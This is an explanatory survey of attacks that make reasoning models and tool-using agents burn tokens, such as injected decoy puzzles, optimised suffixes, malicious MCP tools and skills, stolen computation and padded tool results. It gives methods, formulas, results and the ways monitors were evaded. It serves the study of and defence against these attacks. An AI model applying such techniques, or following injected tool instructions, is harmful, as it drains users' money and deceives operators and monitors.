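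Developers can also lower the reasoning effort on models that have that setting. The attack raised o1's reasoning from 350 tokens to 4,940 at low effort, and from 810 to 10,180 at high effort. The attacked call used about half as many reasoning tokens at low effort, but the proportional increase was slightly larger. Kumar and colleagues propose choosing the effort from the user's question alone, before the model sees any retrieved text, so that text on a page could not raise it. They did not test this.

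### An optimised suffix for reasoning models

*Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies Engorgio's approach to reasoning. The attack adds ten optimised tokens to the end of a question and, like Engorgio, requires access to the model's weights.

The attack starts by generating a very long solution for the model to imitate. It then changes the ten tokens over 1,000 steps to reduce a combined score:

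L = L_target + 50 · L_branch + L_stop

L_target falls as the long solution becomes more likely. It includes only the 1% of tokens in that solution that depend most on the prompt, since common words such as "the" would appear anyway. L_branch falls as words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", become more likely. The program chooses these words by finding the tokens that most often begin sentences in long solutions. L_stop falls as the two end markers become less likely.

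The researchers used two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, based on LLaMA and Qwen, and 50 problems from each of two school mathematics datasets, GSM8K and ORCA. On GSM8K, the LLaMA version's reasoning grew from 574 to 1,914 tokens, its delay from 22 to 55 seconds and its energy use from 4,712 to 12,827 joules. The Qwen version's reasoning grew ninefold, from 169 to 1,531 tokens, but its written answers became shorter, so its total output, which is what a provider would bill, grew only 3.6 times.

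Accuracy did not drop much, and the LLaMA version's score on GSM8K rose from 70% to 92%. Longer reasoning may have helped these small models. An owner who checked only the service's answers might mistake the attack for an improvement.

The suffixes worked unevenly on larger models. Those made on the Qwen version added 596 tokens to o3-mini's average output and 260 to DeepSeek-R1's, while those made on the LLaMA version slightly shortened DeepSeek-R1's output. Si and colleagues suggest that a suffix transfers better between models that divide text into tokens the same way, as Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 do. This can't be the whole explanation, since both kinds of suffix lengthened the output of OpenAI's models. At $40 per million tokens, 596 extra tokens cost about 2.4 cents. The study did not test any defences.

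### ThinkTrap needs only the length of the reply

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026) removes the need for access to the model's weights. The attacker sends prompts through the public interface and counts the tokens returned.

The hard part is finding a good prompt with few queries. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, often about 4,000, so a 20-token prompt gives an attacker some 80,000 numbers to adjust. ThinkTrap adjusts only 20. It multiplies this short list, z, by a fixed random table, A, to get the full list, E:

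E = Az

It then replaces each part of E with the nearest real token in a public model's vocabulary and sends the resulting text to the victim. An evolutionary search tries a batch of lists, keeps those that produce the longest replies, and draws the next batch from similar lists.

Li and colleagues attacked eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Llama 3.2. They compared ThinkTrap with difficult questions, requests for detail, sponge examples and a method that changes individual words. For four of the models, a 10,000-token search found a prompt whose reply reached the experiment's 4,096-token limit. The search cost about two cents on DeepSeek-R1 and ten cents on Gemini. The other four models needed searches of up to 100,000 tokens. ThinkTrap generally beat the alternatives, though sponge examples did better on Llama 3.2 when the search was limited to very few tokens.

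The 4,096-token limit makes these successes hard to judge. In tests by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6,407 tokens on ordinary reasoning puzzles and 18,136 on competition mathematics, so a reply of 4,096 tokens would not have been unusually long. ThinkTrap shows that an attacker can find very short prompts that produce long replies, but it does not show that those replies are longer than replies to hard questions. Li and colleagues did not measure answer quality either.

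ThinkTrap prompts also transfer poorly. Prompts made for a small DeepSeek version of Llama produced fewer than 800 tokens on other Llama models. They worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek examples, which suggests that the vulnerability comes from that training rather than from Llama's design.

The researchers tested two defences on a server running a 70-billion-parameter model. One stopped replies that kept repeating the same four-token sequences. The service still collapsed after a few tens of attack prompts, because the replies repeated ideas more than exact words. The other defence paused each request after a fixed number of tokens and moved it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running but delayed legitimate long answers, and several attackers acting together could still fill the queue. Pausing a request shares out the machine's time, but it wouldn't reduce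 the bill of a customer who pays by the token unless the service also ended the request.

### Do these attacks work on newer models?

Liu and colleagues ran several older attacks against ten models, three of them commercial. They also built ReasoningBomb, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write short puzzles that take a long time to solve. Waiting for the victim's full reply would slow this training, so a small predictor estimates the reply's length from the internal state of a model that the attacker runs. The estimate takes a fifth of a millisecond, while full replies took between 23 and 191 seconds. The table gives the average number of tokens the commercial models generated.

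| Input | Claude 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | 401 | 1,232 | 781 |
| Competition mathematics | 9,591 | 2,222 | 11,534 |
| Engorgio, 128-token setting | 298 | 258 | 815 |
| OverThink-style decoys | 10,754 | 11,301 | 5,415 |
| AutoDoS | 32,285 | 8,460 | 18,684 |
| ReasoningBomb, 256-token setting | 24,701 | 6,783 | 21,646 |

Engorgio prompts, made at a 128-token setting for this test, failed on Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, where they produced less text than short factual questions did. This shows that the prompts don't carry over to models whose weights the attacker lacks. An attacker with the weights of a recent open model might still succeed.

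Decoys remained much more effective. GPT-5 used the fewest tokens of the three on competition mathematics, but OverThink-style decoys made it generate five times as many. Results varied widely between runs, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged only 1,067 tokens with the same decoys. AutoDoS, which uses prompts of about 5,200 tokens to request very long responses, worked best on Claude 4.5. It caused little reasoning across the reasoning models, and most of the cost came from visible output.

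ReasoningBomb's puzzles made the ten models generate an average of 18,759 tokens, which costs 75 cents at $40 per million. Liu and colleagues also report an amplification factor of 287 for a shorter version, but this is the ratio of tokens generated to tokens in the prompt. The 256-token version generated 1.6 times as many tokens as competition mathematics problems. Puzzles written by language models without the special training still drew an average of 12,000 to 14,000 tokens, so an attacker could get most of the effect by asking a chatbot for hard puzzles. Such puzzles are also difficult to block because they look like something a user might sincerely ask. A combined check of inputs and outputs caught only 1.6% of ReasoningBomb's puzzles.

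Kumar and colleagues found ReasoningBomb much weaker than OverThink on o1. ReasoningBomb raised reasoning from 920 tokens to only 1,100, compared with 13,500 for OverThink. Each team found its own attack much stronger, which may be partly because they tested in different settings. Liu and colleagues sent their puzzles as the user's request, whereas Kumar and colleagues studied questions answered from retrieved pages, where solving a stray puzzle is less clearly part of the task.

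The newest model in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, Claude Fable 5 (released in June 2026), generated 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. GPT-5 generated 3,610 and the older o3-mini 2,180, although both used about 560 on the same questions without an attack. Models that decide for themselves how long to reason are therefore still vulnerable, because the attack makes the input look as if it needs more reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these figures are only a guide to how current ones would behave.

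Two other papers from 2026 also use meaningful text rather than scrambled tokens. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* lengthens reasoning by assigning the model a persona. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* places text where a robot's camera will see it. Arbitrary text did not reliably slow the robot's model, but text that combined a numerical scenario with an ethical conflict and instructions about reasoning and format worked much better. The first 32 tokens of a reply helped predict its length, which let the attackers discard weak candidates with little computation. A provider might use the same tokens to detect expensive replies early, though this would also flag replies to legitimate hard questions.

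*Inducing Overthink* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the best candidates, to search for problems that make a model reason at excessive length. Kumar and colleagues object that these problems are visibly mangled and that a consistency check would catch them. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an attacker who supplies the model can plant hidden triggers in it that later set off excessive reasoning, similar to sponge poisoning of earlier networks.

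The largest amplification factor in this literature comes from *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a study of agents that pay for services online. It reports a peak of 1,880× in live tests of GPT-5.3-Codex. The study used only five attack prompts per model, so the peak is weak evidence of a typical attack's effect. Its higher figure for o3, 3,213×, was estimated from ratios in earlier research, not measured directly. The study's defence cut the cost of reasoning by 47%, but the peak case would still cost hundreds of times the baseline.

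### What an output limit can and cannot do

A maximum-output setting puts a firm ceiling on the tokens a model generates in one call, including its reasoning. If a call reads I input tokens and the limit is M, its cost cannot exceed

I × input price + M × output price

apart from tool fees. At $40 per million output tokens, a limit of 32,768 allows $1.31 of output, 4,096 allows 16 cents and 1,024 allows 4 cents. No wording in the prompt can raise these amounts.

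Li and colleagues are more pessimistic about output limits, because they were trying to keep a server available. They sent ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute to a small model on four consumer graphics cards. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the server slowed down almost as much as it did with the normal maximum of 32,768. Even 256 tokens was too many, and only a limit of 128 kept the service stable. For a customer paying by the token, though, the 1,024-token limit would still cut the largest possible output charge by 97%.

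The limit M is hard to choose. On competition mathematics, Claude 4.5 averaged 9,591 tokens and DeepSeek-R1 18,136, so a limit of 4,096 would cut off many legitimate answers. Yet GPT-5 and Fable 5 used fewer than 4,000 reasoning tokens under OverThink's generic attack, so most such calls would probably stay within the same limit. A short factual question and a proof need very different limits, so an application that handles only one kind of task can set a much tighter one.

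A token limit can also leave the user without an answer. OverThink made o1 generate about 7,200 tokens on an average FreshQA question, but the user still got a correct reply. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, a typical attacked call would end while the model was still working on the decoy. If the host retried and reached the limit again, it would pay for 8,192 tokens, more than the attack cost without the limit, and still have no answer for the user. A host that sets a tight limit should therefore not automatically retry a call that reached it, at least not with the same retrieved text.

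The setting also doesn't limit the number of calls. Forty calls, each within a limit of 4,096 tokens, can generate $6.55 of output. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clawdrain* that attacks such as Engorgio and OverThink target a single call and miss the costs that build up as an agent works with its tools. Much of that cost comes from input that the model rereads on every call, which Zhang and colleagues measure and which an output limit does not cap.

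## How can a malicious tool multiply an agent's calls?

A limit of M output tokens per call still allows nM tokens over n calls, and a tool's replies influence how many calls the agent makes. MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes attackers who use injected instructions or poisoned tool data to push an agent into needless, expensive tool calls. Such an attack can last longest if the agent has a plausible reason for every call and the user still gets an answer.

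### A tool that holds back its result

A group of tools can make an agent loop, but a single tool is enough to prolong its work. Zhou and colleagues start with a benign MCP server, the program through which a supplier offers its tools. They rewrite text the agent sees, such as the tool's input description, progress messages and error messages, and add a rule that delays the result. The tool keeps its name and function, and its last reply contains the same data as the benign version's.

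The rewritten description requires two extra inputs: a counter that marks the current stage of the job, and a long list of numbers whose only purpose is to make the model write it out. If the counter and the list are correct, the server replies that the job is in progress and requests the next stage. If the model has shortened the list or made a mistake, the server requests the same stage again. It returns the real result only after the model submits a correct list at the final stage.

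The agent complies because it doesn't yet have the data the user asked for, and each reply makes another call look like the way to get it. Legitimate services also split jobs into stages, so the procedure alone isn't suspicious. The list is expensive because the model generates the inputs to a tool call, and the provider bills them as output. Long pages like those from the malicious search tool cost less per token because they count as input.

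### How the researchers tuned the wording

The attacker looks for a server text θ that makes the model write as much as possible while the agent still completes most tasks:

maximise E[C(θ)], subject to P(success) ≥ p_min

C is the number of output tokens in the whole run, and p_min is the lowest success rate the attacker will accept. Zhou and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play board games. Each position in the tree is one version of the server's text, and each move makes one of 16 small edits. Some edits make the next call seem more necessary, some insist on the complete list, and some reword the error messages. A language model carries out the edits, and trial runs score each new version:

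r = α·m + β·m·l

Here m is 1 if the agent went through the required stages in order and 0 if it did not, and l is 1 if its lists reached the target length. The second term contains m as well as l, so a long list scores nothing if the agent abandons the procedure. To decide which version to work on next, the program compares them by

Q + c·√( ln(1 + N) / (1 + n) )

where Q is a version's average score, n counts the program's visits to it, N counts the visits to the version it came from, and c sets the weight of the second part. That part is largest for versions the program has rarely visited, which keeps it from settling on the first edit that works.

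The search needs no access to the target model's weights. It began with one handwritten version, and successful versions became starting points for other tools and models. Without the search, a handwritten version still made the models generate between 32,853 and 71,032 tokens per query, but it worked less reliably. With Qwen on ToolBench, one of the two test sets, the search raised average output from 37,425 to 65,273 tokens and the attack's success rate from 51.3% to 80.5%.

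### Results for six models

ToolBench and BFCL are collections of tasks that test how well models use tools. The researchers kept the 261 ToolBench tasks and 203 BFCL tasks that need a single tool. They ran six models in a simulated agent and replaced live data with fixed placeholder values.

| Model | ToolBench output tokens | Growth | Success | BFCL output tokens | Growth | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
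| Llama 3.3 70B | 260 → 81,830 | 315× | 98% → 96% | 195 → 77,052 | 395× | 100% → 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 638 → 65,273 | 102× | 95% → 81% | 770 → 67,585 | 88× | 99% → 83% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 → 63,694 | 100× | 95% → 83% | 389 → 67,656 | 174× | 89% → 83% |
| Mistral Large | 127 → 61,354 | 483× | 91% → 81% | 87 → 57,255 | 658× | 84% → 78% |
| Llama-DeepSeek 70B | 197 → 65,546 | 333× | 87% → 79% | 157 → 68,464 | 436× | 95% → 76% |
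| Seed 32B | 1,298 → 85,037 | 66× | 90% → 84% | 950 → 90,298 | 95× | 98% → 92% |

The first success figure is the share of tasks the agent completed with the honest tool. The second is the share it completed while also following the attacker's procedure. The second figure excludes tasks the agent answered correctly without following the procedure, so the attack may have harmed accuracy less than it appears to from the table.

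The growth factors differ tenfold, but the attacked outputs are fairly similar. Mistral Large on BFCL has the largest factor and the smallest attacked output. The experiment's settings explain much of the similarity. The attack had a budget of six tool calls of up to 16,384 tokens each, or 98,304 tokens excluding the final answer. The models generated between 58% and 92% of that. At $40 per million output tokens, an attacked query would cost between $2.29 and $3.61. A supplier could demand more stages, which would raise the bill until the agent or the host ended the run or the context filled up.

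For comparison, the researchers tested OverThink's decoys, which produced between 369 and 13,053 tokens. OverThink normally puts its decoys in a retrieved page, but these tasks don't retrieve one, so the researchers put them in the user's question. The comparison may therefore understate OverThink's effect.

The attack also used roughly 100 to 560 times as much energy as the honest tool. While a model works on a request, the graphics cards hold intermediate results for all the text so far in the key-value cache. Peak use of this cache rose from typically under 1% to between 35% and 74%, which left less room for other requests. Harmless work running alongside the attack slowed by about 50% on average and by 65% in the worst case. An organisation with its own machines would therefore notice the attack as a slow service.

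### Why the monitors missed it

Zhou and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which flags improbable text, as in the Engorgio experiments. The attack's text scored between 11 and 15, well below the thresholds of 39 to 94 that they had set from honest tool descriptions. It passed because it consisted of plain English instructions, which are easy for a model to predict.

The researchers then prompted the models to watch their own behaviour and abort anything suspicious. They also gave the full record of each run to Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, two models that classify text as safe or unsafe. All three monitors flagged fewer than 3% of the runs attacked this way, but they often flagged runs attacked with OverThink. Kumar and colleagues had found that OverThink's decoys passed three screening products. OverThink may have been easier to detect here because these monitors saw the whole run,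 where a stray puzzle looks out of place.

Safety classifiers check for dangerous content, and a list of numbers isn't dangerous. Their failure is little evidence against a monitor that checks for wasted work, which Zhou and colleagues did not test. Limits on tokens and calls capped the cost, but the attack tended to use up whatever they allowed.

### The same procedure on OpenClaw

In the simulator, the agent could call only the malicious tool. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang tried the procedure on an agent with other options. They used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines, and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro with real billing. Users can install any of the more than 5,700 third-party skills in OpenClaw's public registry with a single command.

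The malicious skill, Clawdrain, fetches the latest BBC headline. Its instructions present the counter and the number list as a check that the data provider requires, and a script in the skill accepts or rejects each list before releasing the headline. The researchers wrote these instructions by hand, without a search program. Gemini's output treated the explanation as true and in one instance described the check as "fascinatingly complex".

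| Skill | Numbers per list | Stages | Output tokens | Session context | Headline delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | none | none | 425 | 28,000 | Yes |
| Clawdrain, version 1 | 50 | 2 | 14,000 | 125,000 | Yes |
| Clawdrain, version 2 | 1,000 | 3 | 14,000 | 190,000 | Yes |
| Clawdrain, version 3 | 2,000 | 5 | 28,000 | 249,000 | No |

Dong, Feng and Wang calculate amplification from the number of tokens in the cumulative session context. They report a factor of 6 to 7 for the two successful versions and about 9 for the failed one. Their rounded token counts give 4.5 for version 1, 6.8 for version 2 and 8.9 for version 3.

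These factors look much smaller than 658 partly because Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens. Output tokens grew 33-fold in version 2 of Clawdrain and 66-fold in version 3, about the same as the smallest factor in the simulator. A benign OpenClaw session already has a context of 28,000 tokens, so a given amount of extra text produces a smaller factor when measured against that context.

The attack was also weaker in absolute terms. Version 2's 14,000 output tokens would cost 56 cents at $40 per million, about a quarter of the output cost of the cheapest attacked query in the simulator. Dong, Feng and Wang chose short lists and few stages to keep the procedure plausible, and their agent could write programs. With version 2, the script rejected Gemini's first two attempts at the list because of mistakes at positions 372 and 570. On the third attempt, Gemini generated the list with a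 one-line Python command, saved it in a file and reused the file afterward. This replaced roughly 1,000 output tokens with about 30.

But version 1 needed only two lists of 50 numbers, a few hundred tokens at most, and it produced about as much output as version 2. Most of version 1's output must have come from something other than the lists, perhaps reasoning about an unfamiliar procedure. A skill could make scripting harder by requiring a fresh value in every list. Dong, Feng and Wang describe this idea but report no results for it.

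### When the agent gives up

With version 3, the script rejected several lists, and Gemini concluded that the skill's verification system was faulty. It then tried the honest skill, searched the web for another source, stopped stuck processes and retried the original service. After more than 11 minutes, it still had not produced a headline. Version 2 had succeeded in under two minutes and used less context.

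An evaluation that counts only completed tasks would classify version 3 as a failed attack, although it was the most expensive of the three. Dong, Feng and Wang therefore suggest that an attacker might do better to make the procedure too hard, because the agent's attempts to recover add cost without any extra design work. Their evidence is weak. Version 3 also required longer lists and more stages, and they seem to have run each version only once, so we don't know how much of the cost came from recovery. A failure also gives the user a reason to inspect the skill, as Gemini's message about a faulty system might have done.

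How much the user can see depends on the interface. In a chat application such as Telegram, OpenClaw shows every tool call, including the long lists. Its terminal interface shows only brief progress messages, which the skill can make sound routine. A scheduled job may show nothing, so an attack that a watchful user would spot in a chat could run unseen overnight.

OpenClaw includes the instructions of every enabled skill in every model call, so an overlong skill raises the cost even of tasks that never use it. Dong, Feng and Wang did not measure this effect.

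### A status tool that reports accurately

Both procedures so far give the agent a false reason to call again. In OverServe, Yu and colleagues instead use a tool whose replies are all accurate. The attacker is a customer of the software company that pays for the model.

Suppose a customer asks the agent to create a channel in a workplace chat system, post a message, and confirm that the staff directory has finished synchronising before it stops. Each call to the customer's tool reads the synchronisation state once and reports either that it is complete or how many records remain. The tool contains no loop and no instruction to call again. If nobody is changing the directory, the agent checks once and stops, but if changes keep arriving, some records always remain and the agent may keep checking long after it has posted the message.

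With one combination of tool and prompt, the agent made 5 calls in each of two baseline runs, including one status check. In each of two runs where the status stayed pending, it made 42 calls, 38 of them status checks, and stopped only because it reached the experiment's limit of 40 model turns. Every run passed the checks on its original task.

The researchers simulated the pending status in these runs. In separate tests with Qwen3.8-27B, they also simulated the process behind that status. One program added an update every three seconds while another cleared one every four. The backlog therefore grew by about one update every 12 seconds, so an accurate status would never be "complete". The table gives median calls for several variations.

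| Condition | All calls | Status checks | Reached 40-turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request only, updates continue | 4 | 0 | No |
| Confirmation requested, no new updates | 5 | 1 | No |
| Confirmation requested, ten updates and then none | 37 | 33 | No |
| Confirmation requested, updates stop after 45 seconds | 40 | 36 | Yes |
| Confirmation requested, updates continue | 40 | 36 | Yes |
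| As above, but the tool's target is the version it first saw | 22 | 18 | No |

Without the request for confirmation, the agent never used the tool. This supports the claim that the prompt and the tool work as a pair, although in other tests a tool description that stressed completion sometimes got an agent to check without an added request. When the tool fixed its target at the first check, the agent could finish even though newer updates were still arriving.

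How often the agent checks also matters. When updates stopped after 45 seconds, the backlog needed at least a minute from the start of the test to clear, and the agent used up its 40 turns before then. If it had waited a minute between checks, two or three checks would have been enough. If updates never stopped, waiting would only spread the cost over a longer time. Yu and colleagues did not show that real business services stay unfinished for long enough to sustain the attack.

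### How much does OverServe add to the bill?

The 42 calls mostly reflect the limit of 40 turns. On the same task with a limit of 200, a similar pair raised the number of calls from 5 to 200. The paper's largest increase was by a factor of 94, when Claude Sonnet 5's requests on AppWorld, a set of simulated applications, rose from 29 to about 2,720. Across five business benchmarks, the geometric mean of the factor was 10.3, and model averages ranged from 4.1 for Sonnet 5 to 19.3 for Qwen3.8-27B. Yu and colleagues selected the tasks, and some of their figures use the largest count recorded instead of the median, so a typical task might show less growth.

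The effect was also smaller when tool descriptions were reused across models and no request was added to the prompt. In this setup, calls on customer-support tasks rose 3.6-fold for Qwen and 1.6- to 2.2-fold for three other models.

An attacker could combine OverServe with a method that makes agents choose a tool more often. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by optimising the tool's description, then adjusts the tool's replies to steer the agents. Such a method could also help the supplier of a number-list tool, whose attack begins only once an agent has picked the tool. *Sponge Tool Attack* (2026) instead rewrites the user's prompt and leaves the tools unchanged.

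In tests with a 40-turn limit, OverServe raised calls 7- to 10-fold, while A2M raised them at most 1.5-fold and Sponge Tool Attack less than 2-fold. The comparison favours OverServe, because Yu and colleagues used pairs they had already selected for it but gave A2M a single published reply, adapted to the new setting.

In the same tests, the median OverServe run used 8.7 times as many input and output tokens as the task normally needs. Much of this was the same context, reread at every check. If repeated text is counted only once, the factor falls to 1.6. Both figures measure tokens, not money, but a host with good caching would probably pay closer to 1.6 times the normal amount than 8.7 times.

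### Would a review catch the tool?

Yu and colleagues ran 22 of their tools through several detectors. Four security scanners and a language model review flagged none, while two research detectors flagged one and three tools respectively. A simple check for outstanding work that keeps changing flagged six, the most of any method. The detectors examined the tools without the prompt that activates them, and a reviewer who tested such a tool on a quiet system would see it report completion immediately.

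When a language model reviewed the prompt, the same request could pass or fail depending on the attempt. The pass mark was 0.70, and one version of the confirmation request scored 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90 in three attempts, while a paraphrase scored 0.40, 0.70 and 0.75. A better reviewer might not help much, since an honest customer could easily want the directory up to date before the agent stops.

### A tool that takes computation for itself

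The extra work in these attacks is useless to everyone, but *LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a tool supplier can make the victim's model do work that the attacker wants.

The tool normally does its advertised job. When a trigger occurs, such as a particular word in the request or a certain number of calls, it computes the correct result but stores it and returns a question from the attacker's server instead. The agent treats the question as part of its task and answers it in the next tool call. The tool forwards the answer to the attacker, then gives the agent the stored result so the user's task can continue.

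The researchers tested four models and three agent programs. The users' tasks came from GAIA (research tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and the attacker's questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. DeepSeek V3.1 correctly answered an average of 77.25% of the attacker's questions across several set-ups, which is the paper's main success rate. The model normally scores 87.1% on MMLU. With one agent program on the GAIA tasks, the success rate was 75.6% for GPT-4o and 43.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

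The stolen work generally took more than 6,000 tokens per user task, on average 18.6% of what a normal task uses, and added about three seconds. Token use for the same task can vary widely between runs, and in some tests the average total was lower with the malicious tool than without it, so an owner who looked only at the bill could easily miss the theft.

This theft is inefficient, however, because most of the 6,000 tokens were context the model had to reread. At $8 per million, all 6,000 would cost about 5 cents. Asking a model the same multiple-choice question directly might take a few hundred tokens, so the victim loses much more than the attacker gains. To correct wrong answers, the researchers suggest giving the same question to several victims and comparing the replies, which would multiply the losses without answering any more questions.

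The attack had little effect on the user's own task with some of the agents, but with one called Pydantic-AI, accuracy fell in six of seven categories, by 7 to 25 percentage points. The researchers' conclusion that the attack has little effect on the task therefore doesn't hold for that agent. Its users might notice worse answers before they noticed a larger bill.

Scanning the tool's code did not reveal the attack. The scanner MCP-scan gave one warning, prompted by harmless wording in a calculator's description, and MCP-watch listed the same 13 problems for malicious and benign tools. A supplier could also keep the tool harmless until many people had adopted it and start the theft later, so a clean test before installation would be weak evidence that the tool is safe.

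Zhang and colleagues then had language models examine the records of finished runs. When asked whether a record showed a hidden attack, the models caught 61% of the attacked runs and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. Detection ranged from 39% to 96% and was lowest on OWL, an agent with more complicated records. When asked instead whether the agent had strayed from its task and wasted resources, the models caught nearly every attack but also flagged 81% of the honest runs. Even with the first question, about nine in ten alarms would be false if one run in a hundred contained an attack.

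## Why does one tool result keep adding to the bill?

A tool's reply costs money again each time the host sends it back to the model. *Persistent Billable State*, the paper by Zhang, Xia and colleagues that describes the search tool with endless pages, is about this repeated charge. The title is their term for text from an outside tool that the host keeps and includes in later model calls. Their attacks can do the same damage with an ordinary-looking search result instead of number lists or status checks.

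### What happens to the first page of results

When the search tool returns page 1, the host sends it to the model, and the provider charges for it as input. Unless the host shortens or removes page 1, it is sent and charged for again with every later call. The user or owner accepted the tool once, but often nobody decides whether page 1 is still worth paying for at the tenth call. Zhang and colleagues argue that the host should decide, because it has information about the task, the budget and where the text came from.

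Suppose page 1 has 1,000 tokens and the run takes 20 model calls. The first call happens before the page arrives, so the model reads the page 19 times. At GPT-6 Astra's $10 per million input tokens, those readings cost 19 cents. With perfect caching they cost about 3 cents, most of it for storing the page and reading it back 18 times. If the page arrived just before the last call, the model would read it once. Padding therefore adds the most cost when it arrives early in a run.

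The suggestion to continue costs the victim more the later it appears. In the earlier example with 1,000-token results, the twentieth call reads 21,000 tokens, so a short sentence that leads to one more call at that point adds far more to the bill than another 1,000 tokens of padding would.

Tool results accumulate in the same way without an attacker. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, examined a coding agent that fixes reported bugs. Its average run took 40 steps and produced a conversation of 48,400 tokens, 30,400 of them from tool results. The model read about a million tokens in total, so it read each token roughly 20 times on average. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that rereading cached text was the largest cost in every stage of Claude Sonnet 4.5's coding runs, even at the discounted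 price. An attacker who pads a tool result increases what is already the largest charge, so only the size of the bill would look unusual.

### Six attacks and what they enlarge

Zhang and colleagues built DoW-Bench, a test system in which a malicious tool can attack in six ways. Each attack mainly increases the input the host keeps, the output the model writes, or the number of turns.

| Attack | Mainly enlarges | What the tool does |
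|---|---|---|
| Direct | Retained input | Returns padded results and suggests continuing |
| Polymorphic | Retained input | Changes the form and length of the padding each time |
| Stealth | Retained input | Starts with small results and sends large ones later |
| Adaptive | Retained input | Adjusts the size of its results to the agent's behaviour |
| Weaponised output | Generated output | Returns text that leads the model to write at length |
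| Cross-tool chaining | Number of turns | Spreads the repeated requests over several tools |

The padding in the direct and cross-tool attacks came in blocks of only 400 to 1,000 tokens, less than half an average web page. Every attack also gives the agent a plausible reason to continue, so the categories overlap. A padded result costs little if the agent stops after reading it, and so does an extra turn if the context is short.

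The four attacks on retained input differ mostly in what a defender would notice. Changing the text could get past a filter that looks for repetition. Starting small delays the sudden growth that a monitor might look for, and lets the agent get further into the task first.

### The results on six model families

The main experiment had 243 runs on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, Nemotron 120B and Qwen 3 235B. Each run started a new session with a request of 2 to 10 tokens, and the test system recorded the tokens and tool calls for each turn. The sessions averaged just over six turns.

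The table shows the median input amplification factor relative to the first call of each session. It leaves out weaponised output and cross-tool chaining, which some of the models could not run.

| Model | Honest | Direct | Polymorphic | Stealth | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 5,778 | 4,205 | 2,428 | 440 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 107 | 140 | 302 | 331 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42 | 40 | 1 | 113 | 119 |
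| Mistral Large | 24 | 4,337 | 5,561 | 2,394 | 269 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55 | 3,600 | 3,847 | 3,007 | 1,426 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1 | 834 | 617 | 485 | 1,011 |

The record of 14,293 came from a direct attack on Mistral Large, where the median for the same attack was 4,337. In honest sessions, five of the six models also read between 24 and 55 times their first input, so a factor of 40 does not show whether a tool is malicious.

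Much of the difference in how badly models are affected comes from how long they keep going. The crude direct attack worked very well on GPT-4o and Mistral Large but failed on Llama, where all nine direct sessions ended within two turns. The stealth and adaptive attacks kept Llama going longer and did more damage. Across the table's 24 combinations of model and attack, the factor correlated at 0.79 with the average number of turns. When the researchers cut recorded attacks off after two to four turns, the gap between the more and less affected models shrank from about 4-fold to 1.5-fold.

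An owner can't rely on a model to stop early, though. The polymorphic attack on Llama had a median factor of 1, meaning the session typically ended after one call, but one of its 11 runs reached 2,437. Costs vary even without an attack. Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 coding problems and found that the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest on the same problem. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

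GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were no longer current when the paper appeared in September 2026, and newer models may stop sooner or continue longer. The stored records also lack some settings, including the maximum number of turns, so it isn't always clear whether the model stopped on its own or reached a limit. The researchers withheld their code and data because of the risk of misuse, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests on newer models.

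### How can a factor of 14,293 cost so little?

The factor is so large because the first call reads so few tokens. If the first call read only a 10-token request, a session with a factor of 14,293 would read 142,930 tokens, which would cost $1.14 at $8 per million.

Now suppose the session took ten calls and the host also sent 2,000 tokens of instructions each time, as a real application might. The total would rise to 162,930 tokens, and the victim would pay $1.30, which is 16 cents more. But the factor would fall to 81, about 176 times smaller, because the first call would now contain 2,010 tokens.

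Zhang and colleagues could calculate prices for 69 attacked sessions and nine honest ones. Of the attacked sessions, 51 cost more than $0.10, where one of the paper's spending limits would have stopped them. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive honest one. The session with the highest price is not necessarily the one with the highest factor.

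The median attacked session cost 71.5 cents and the median honest session 1.4 cents, a ratio of 51. This ratio is a better guide to the damage than 14,293, but it rests on only nine honest sessions, and less than a third of all sessions were priced. The median was $1.29 for the direct attack and only 8 cents for the adaptive one. The prices come from listed input and output rates, so a host that caches well might pay less. In a separate test, caching halved the cost on Mistral but lowered it by only 0.9% on Groq, which runs other developers' models.

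The cost gap is much smaller when honest and malicious tools cause the same number of calls. In 40 matched sessions, each with four turns and four tool calls, the direct attack cost 25% more than honest work on Groq and 31% more on Mistral. The stealth attack cost 12% less than honest work on Groq and about the same on Mistral. Four turns leave little time for history to build up, so these figures understate the effect of padding in a long run. They suggest that the attacks in the main experiment were expensive largely because they prolonged the sessions.

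### When would the sums become serious?

At the median price, a programmer whose agent used such a tool once a day would lose about $21 a month. A company whose agent used it in 1,000 sessions a day would pay $21,450 a month, compared with $420 for honest sessions at their median price. If every session cost as much as the worst one, the monthly bill would be about $102,000.

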